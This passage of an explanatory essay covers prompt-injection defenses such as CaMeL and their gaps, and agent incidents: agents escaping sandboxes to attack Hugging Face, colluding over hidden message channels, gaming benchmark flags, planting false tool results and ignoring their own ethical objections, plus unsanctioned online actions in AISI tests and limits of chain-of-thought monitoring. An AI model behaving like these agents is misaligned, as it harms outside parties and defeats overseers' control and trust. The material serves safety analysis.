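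Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" if an account holds less than $1,000. Otherwise, the program skips that line and CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is at least $1,000. CaMeL also runs inside a loop that retries after a blocked action, and it doesn't track that loop. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

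Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that this label tracking has no gaps like those they found in CaMeL's conditionals. An agent built in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers the language and its interpreter, but someone still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks in front of every sensitive function.

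Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several CaMeL agents working together. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, another coordinates, and a third sends messages. The first two agents handle an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data, and it doesn't change what they do. But the coordinator includes the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore reads the planted instruction, and in their test it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

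A proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, though the loss was smaller for stronger models. The policies were off in these experiments, so they tested only the separation of the models.

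The 0.2% figure makes the separate CaMeL agents look safer than they are. It is an average over a standard set of attacks, but a real attacker can choose one that exploits the gap between agents. The 12.9% figure shows that unprotected models resisted most of the attacks, so a developer who tested only a few might wrongly conclude that a system was safe.

*CaMeLoT* also notes that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express rules about a whole run, because CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it. For example, a shop might require that every customer who has paid eventually gets a receipt. An agent breaks this rule by never emailing the receipt, so there is no single action that CaMeL could block.

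### Permitted actions that are wrong in context

Some mistakes would get through even if the tracking were perfect. To pay a bill, an agent has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, which an outsider wrote. A policy that keeps untrusted data out of payments therefore has to make an exception for bills if the agent is to pay them, and that exception also lets the agent pay a forged bill.

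The language designed by Garby and colleagues handles such exceptions with an explicit command that declares a piece of untrusted data acceptable. Both attacks that succeeded against their agent used this command. The command makes exceptions easier for a reviewer to find, but the reviewer still has to know whether a particular bill is genuine. If the user is asked for approval, they have to make the same judgment, possibly after approving fifty harmless payments that day.

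The same difficulty arose with Replit's agent, without an attacker. The same command to delete a table can be right during planned maintenance and disastrous during a code freeze. A developer can forbid deletions during a freeze, but must first think of that case and give the interpreter a reliable way to detect a freeze.

The agent that mixed up two cities called San José would have broken none of the rules in this section. Its user had asked it to book a hotel, the booking site was permitted, and no attacker had tampered with the data. A spending limit or free cancellation would have reduced the loss, but the agent would still have booked a hotel in the wrong city, the San José in California.

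## Does the danger depend on whether the model really reasons?

A parser that accepts only arithmetic protects its user equally well whether the model reasons or only imitates reasoning. People still draw conclusions about safety from that dispute. Some say that a text generator has no intentions, so it is harmless, or that an imitator can cause accidents but can't carry out a long attack. Others worry that written reasoning is too unreliable to reveal a harmful action in advance, or that the word "reasoning" makes people trust models too much and obscures who is responsible for them.

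### Harm without intentions

According to the argument from intentions, a language model only computes probabilities for the next token. It wants nothing, so it can't want to hurt anyone. But an interpreter doesn't check whether anyone wanted the result of a command before running it. The expected harm is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, H(s, R)$$

Here $x$ is the model's input, $s$ is a string it might write, and $H(s, R)$ is the harm that results when an interpreter runs $s$ with permissions $R$. Suppose an agent writes a command that deletes the customer database in one task out of 10,000, and a company runs 100,000 tasks a year. The company can expect ten deletions a year, or one if better training makes the command ten times rarer. It can expect none if the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete the database.

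Whether the model reasons can affect $P$, because it affects which strings the model is likely to write, but it does not change $H$ for any given string.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, agents running OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's early explanation that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements may be right, but the agents still gained control of servers and obtained some private data.

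The argument from intentions is more useful if "intention" means something observable, such as looking for another way in when the first is blocked. If a model lacked intentions even in this sense, blocking one dangerous action would usually be enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in early July the company's security team closed one of the routes its agents had been misusing and rebuilt the affected service, but within days other agents running the same model had found new routes. The agents may have had no wishes or feelings, but a defender would have been wrong to assume that they would stop at the first obstacle.

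### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

If long harmful plans require reasoning, a model that only imitates reasoning could be dangerous only by accident. This view is credible because errors compound over many steps, and a real attacker has to adjust when something unexpected happens. A model that only writes plausible next steps might delete the wrong file, but it should fail long before taking over a company's network.

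The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures this on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the entire network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

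According to a summary on the blog AppSec Adventures (2026), a person would need an estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, and the model completed 22 steps on average. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version's results on a second simulation are stronger evidence of improvement, because it succeeded in three of ten attempts and no model had solved that simulation before.

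If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get about 96% of steps right to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten. Mythos Preview may have needed a lower success rate per step, since an agent can often retry a failed step.

These tests provide limited evidence. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the model didn't have to hide or respond to an opponent. Attack techniques are also well documented, so the model could have combined familiar ones. AISI had asked for an attack, so the results are evidence of ability but little evidence of what a model does unasked.

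### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI obtained evidence about unrequested attacks by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents given two cybersecurity challenges to solve acted against real people and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, harmed nobody.

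AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) notes that AISI had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. So these agents went beyond what AISI wanted, but it's hard to say that they disobeyed a clear rule. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", which simple mistakes don't explain well.

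The Hugging Face agents did have clear instructions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only that flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, for METR and Redwood Research.

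About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents assigned each other work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing a step. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information that only other agents could use later.

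Much of the planning was poor. Several agents had very little data on when their machines would next restart, but made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

Agents worked out within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. Their biggest mistake was to conclude from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool this second check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

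OpenAI's account suggests that imitation could produce some of this behaviour. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. It believes that the unauthorised messages began as a carry-over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. In one case, an agent had stopped because it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as though it now had permission. A model that mostly continues the text it has just read might well respond to the message in this way.

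The servers also acted partly as the verifier in generate and test, because each command either worked or failed. Hundreds of agents shared these results, so each agent needed less insight than the whole operation seems to require. Imitation is a weaker explanation for how the agents found and combined security flaws, because some of the flaws were previously unknown. As with the open problems in mathematics, though, the agents may have applied familiar techniques to new cases.

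The models of mid-2026 can carry out long harmful operations, so either they reason well enough to do so or imitation is enough. In both cases, the claim that an imitator can cause only accidents fails. The Hugging Face attack was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but 700 agents worked towards a common goal for days.

### How anyone knows why they did it

The explanation of the agents' motives relies partly on their chains of thought, and the scientific dispute is about how reliable such text is. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. In a classification of their chains of thought, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 showed an interest in solutions or in other agents' records, and 21 showed a wish to help the other agents.

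The chains also contain evidence that the agents recognised the attack as off limits. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another that the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it". If the chains are a fair record, the early story that the agents didn't know they were hacking is hard to defend. But a network can settle on an action before it writes the justification, as the experiments on tool calls suggested. "Peers doing it" may be why that agent acted, or it may just be what people tend to write before breaking a rule.

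The transcript evidence also calls for caution. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false tool results that the agents themselves had planted. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

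Other evidence doesn't depend on private chains of thought. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. So impossible or very hard tasks look like a real cause, regardless of what the agents wrote about them. The messages are also better evidence than the chains of thought because other agents acted on them. When one agent posted a request to hold off, others waited. Such effects can confirm what a message means, much as they can for a tool call.

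The best test of the stated motives would be to give the same model solvable tasks, or remove the messages from its peers, and count how often it still attacked outside systems. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. That result holds even if every chain of thought from July was a rationalisation.

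### Reading the chain before running the command

If a chain of thought can omit what determined the answer, a monitor that reads it may approve a harmful action because the text looks harmless. The risk is greatest for short actions. A model can write a one-line command to delete a folder without a chain of thought, so the reason for the deletion need not appear in the text.

Monitoring is easier than explaining, though, because a monitor only has to predict that something harmful is coming, and it can do that without learning the true cause. In the "Baby Shark" example, the steered model's chain contained an invented reason for the tool call, but it also included the plan to set the volume to 100. Anyone who read it would have known what the model was about to do, despite being misled about why.

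The chain is even more useful on long, hard tasks because the model has to write down some of its intermediate results, so a plan that takes days is likely to leave traces. The July agents wrote openly in their chains about cheating and attacking a third party. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw no similar effort to disguise the chains, and suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on their contents. In the transcripts with false tool results, the chain could therefore be more accurate than the log of the agent's actions.

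That openness could disappear if a developer lowered the reward whenever a chain mentioned cheating. Training would then make such mentions rarer, either by reducing the cheating or by reducing only the mentions. A monitor would show an improvement in both cases.

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in July, but was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

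False alarms are another problem. Suppose one run in 10,000 is heading for serious harm, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 others, so only about one alert in 112 is real. People who handle such alerts all day may become as careless as people who approve permission prompts. Under OpenAI's sensible new rule for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company now requires monitoring of chains in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in any other use with tools for models of the GPT-6 Astra class.

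A warning in the chain is also useless if nobody can act on it. Several agents wrote that the attack was unethical but carried on, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. Chains can be unfaithful, so a harmless-looking one does not prove safety, but that is a poor reason to ignore a chain in which the model writes that it is about to attack another company.

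### Trust and blame

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling these tokens "reasoning" may give "a false sense of model capability and correctness". Their group found that people accept more answers, right or wrong, when they can see the chain. This supports the argument, but the experiment tested the effect of showing the chain, not of calling it "reasoning". A chain labelled "intermediate tokens" might persuade people just as well.

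Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the importance of how a model reaches its answers depends on the use. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, is also a black box, and scientists use it because its predictions seem to work. Judging a system by its results works well when people can check them before relying on them, as with a proof. It works much less well for an agent's actions, because an email or a deletion takes effect before anyone can check the result. Mitchell also said that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system, and this matters most in cases that nobody has tested.

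The effect on responsibility is harder to measure. OpenAI accurately describes the July events as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but people at OpenAI had decided to run the tests without the safeguards that its public products have, connected the sandboxes to a shared service that turned out to have unknown flaws, and set tasks that no model had ever solved. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

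Someone can excuse a company either by saying that its model reasons or by saying that it only generates text. If "the agents decided" to attack, the fault seems to lie with the agents, and if a text generator produced unlucky tokens, it seems to lie with nobody. The same choice of description arose when Replit's agent deleted a database and then wrote that it had "panicked". In each case, it is more informative to ask who gave the agent its permissions, who knew about earlier problems, and who could have stopped it. For the July runs at AISI, the answers include the institute as well as the companies that trained the models, because AISI chose to switch off safeguards and connect the agents to the internet.

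Still, the language of goals and reasons is useful. OpenAI's account uses it throughout and still lists the company's own failures at some length. Describing the agents as determined to pass an impossible test also points to a remedy OpenAI has adopted, which is to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. A description in terms of token probabilities alone would be equally true, but it would not have pointed to that remedy. The danger is that people will go from saying "it behaves as though it wants to pass" to concluding "it understands what we want".

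### Three possibilities compared

The table shows what a developer or user should expect if models apply general methods, if they combine learned patterns, or if they do some of each.

| | Models reason | Models imitate | Models do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | Sensible steps from a false belief or towards an unwanted goal | Familiar steps in a situation where they don't fit | Either kind, sometimes in one run |
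| Predictability | Better for someone who knows the model's goal and beliefs | Better for cases close to the training data, and sensitive to wording | Success on one task is an uncertain guide to the next |
| Value of reading chains | Highest on long tasks, where the model needs its written steps | May reveal the next action, but explains little | Differs by task, so developers have to measure it |
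| Need to limit permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Hugging Face incident fits the last column best. Spending days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist looks like acting sensibly on a false belief. The agent that dropped its objection when it read "GO" looks more like it was following a familiar script. A developer who prepared for only one of these behaviors would have missed the other.

The answers in the bottom row are the same, but the limits may have to differ. A simple restriction is usually enough to contain a model that writes a forbidden command by accident. A model that searches for ways around a restriction, by whatever process, may find a flaw in the software that enforces it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July evaluations, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The company says it is now adding barriers so that one compromised component no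 longer gives an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.
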